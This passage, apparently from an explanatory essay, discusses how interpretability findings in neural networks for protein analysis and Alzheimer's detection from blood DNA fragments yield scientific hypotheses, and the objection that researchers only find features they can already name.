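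The study also examined apparent mistakes. One entry was active on a short pattern of amino acids called the Nudix box. It was also active in a protein whose Swiss-Prot record did not mention the pattern, and Simon and Zou found support in another database for the pattern being there. The hypothesis therefore has some support, but it concerns only one protein, and such databases often infer these patterns from the same amino acid sequences that the network reads, so the two sources are not fully independent. A laboratory test of what the protein does would be better evidence.

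In January 2026 two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente, drew a more ambitious hypothesis from a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. They found that the network relied especially on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers already used fragment lengths to detect cancer, but the companies presented them as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's. They built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and reported that it also worked in an independent group of patients.

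The test on new patients supports the hypothesis that fragment lengths can help predict Alzheimer's, but it doesn't show why. Cells might break down differently in people with the disease. The lengths might also reflect age, another illness, or how long a blood sample waited before processing, since blood cells in an old sample burst and release longer pieces of DNA. As with the chest X-rays, testing a second group of patients may not rule out these other explanations. Confirming the biological explanation would require identically handled samples and experiments that trace which cells the fragments come from.

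### What about features that nobody can name?

A common objection to all this work is that researchers notice only the features they already have names for. Liu and colleagues admit that a probe requires them to know in advance what to look for. They could find ellipses in their networks because Kepler had described elliptical orbits four centuries earlier. Vafa and colleagues point out that the inductive-bias test has the same limit, because researchers must propose a set of states before testing whether a network respects them. Symbolic regression can produce an unfamiliar formula, but only from the variables and operations that researchers supply.

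Biologists had, by definition, already catalogued the 143 concepts in InterPLM. Many other dictionary entries matched no annotation. Some may represent real biology that nobody has described, while others may be accidents of one training run, like the unstable entries in the GPT-2 study. Simon and Zou used a language model to suggest descriptions for entries, which saves time. But a language model learns its vocabulary from people, so it may overlook a new concept or mistake it for a familiar one.

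The chess study comes closest to avoiding the problem. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that helped another network play, and the grandmasters could learn these concepts from examples without having names for them. Biologists could do something similar with an unlabelled protein feature. They could test in the laboratory whether proteins that strongly activate the feature behave differently from similar proteins that don't. A difference would give them a reason to look for a name for the feature.

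The objection is less damaging to discoveries that connect familiar things in a new way. Halo mass, distance and density all had names before Cranmer and colleagues combined them in a new formula. Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease also had names before they were linked. Le Verrier needed no new concept to propose Neptune, because he already understood planets and the law of gravitation.
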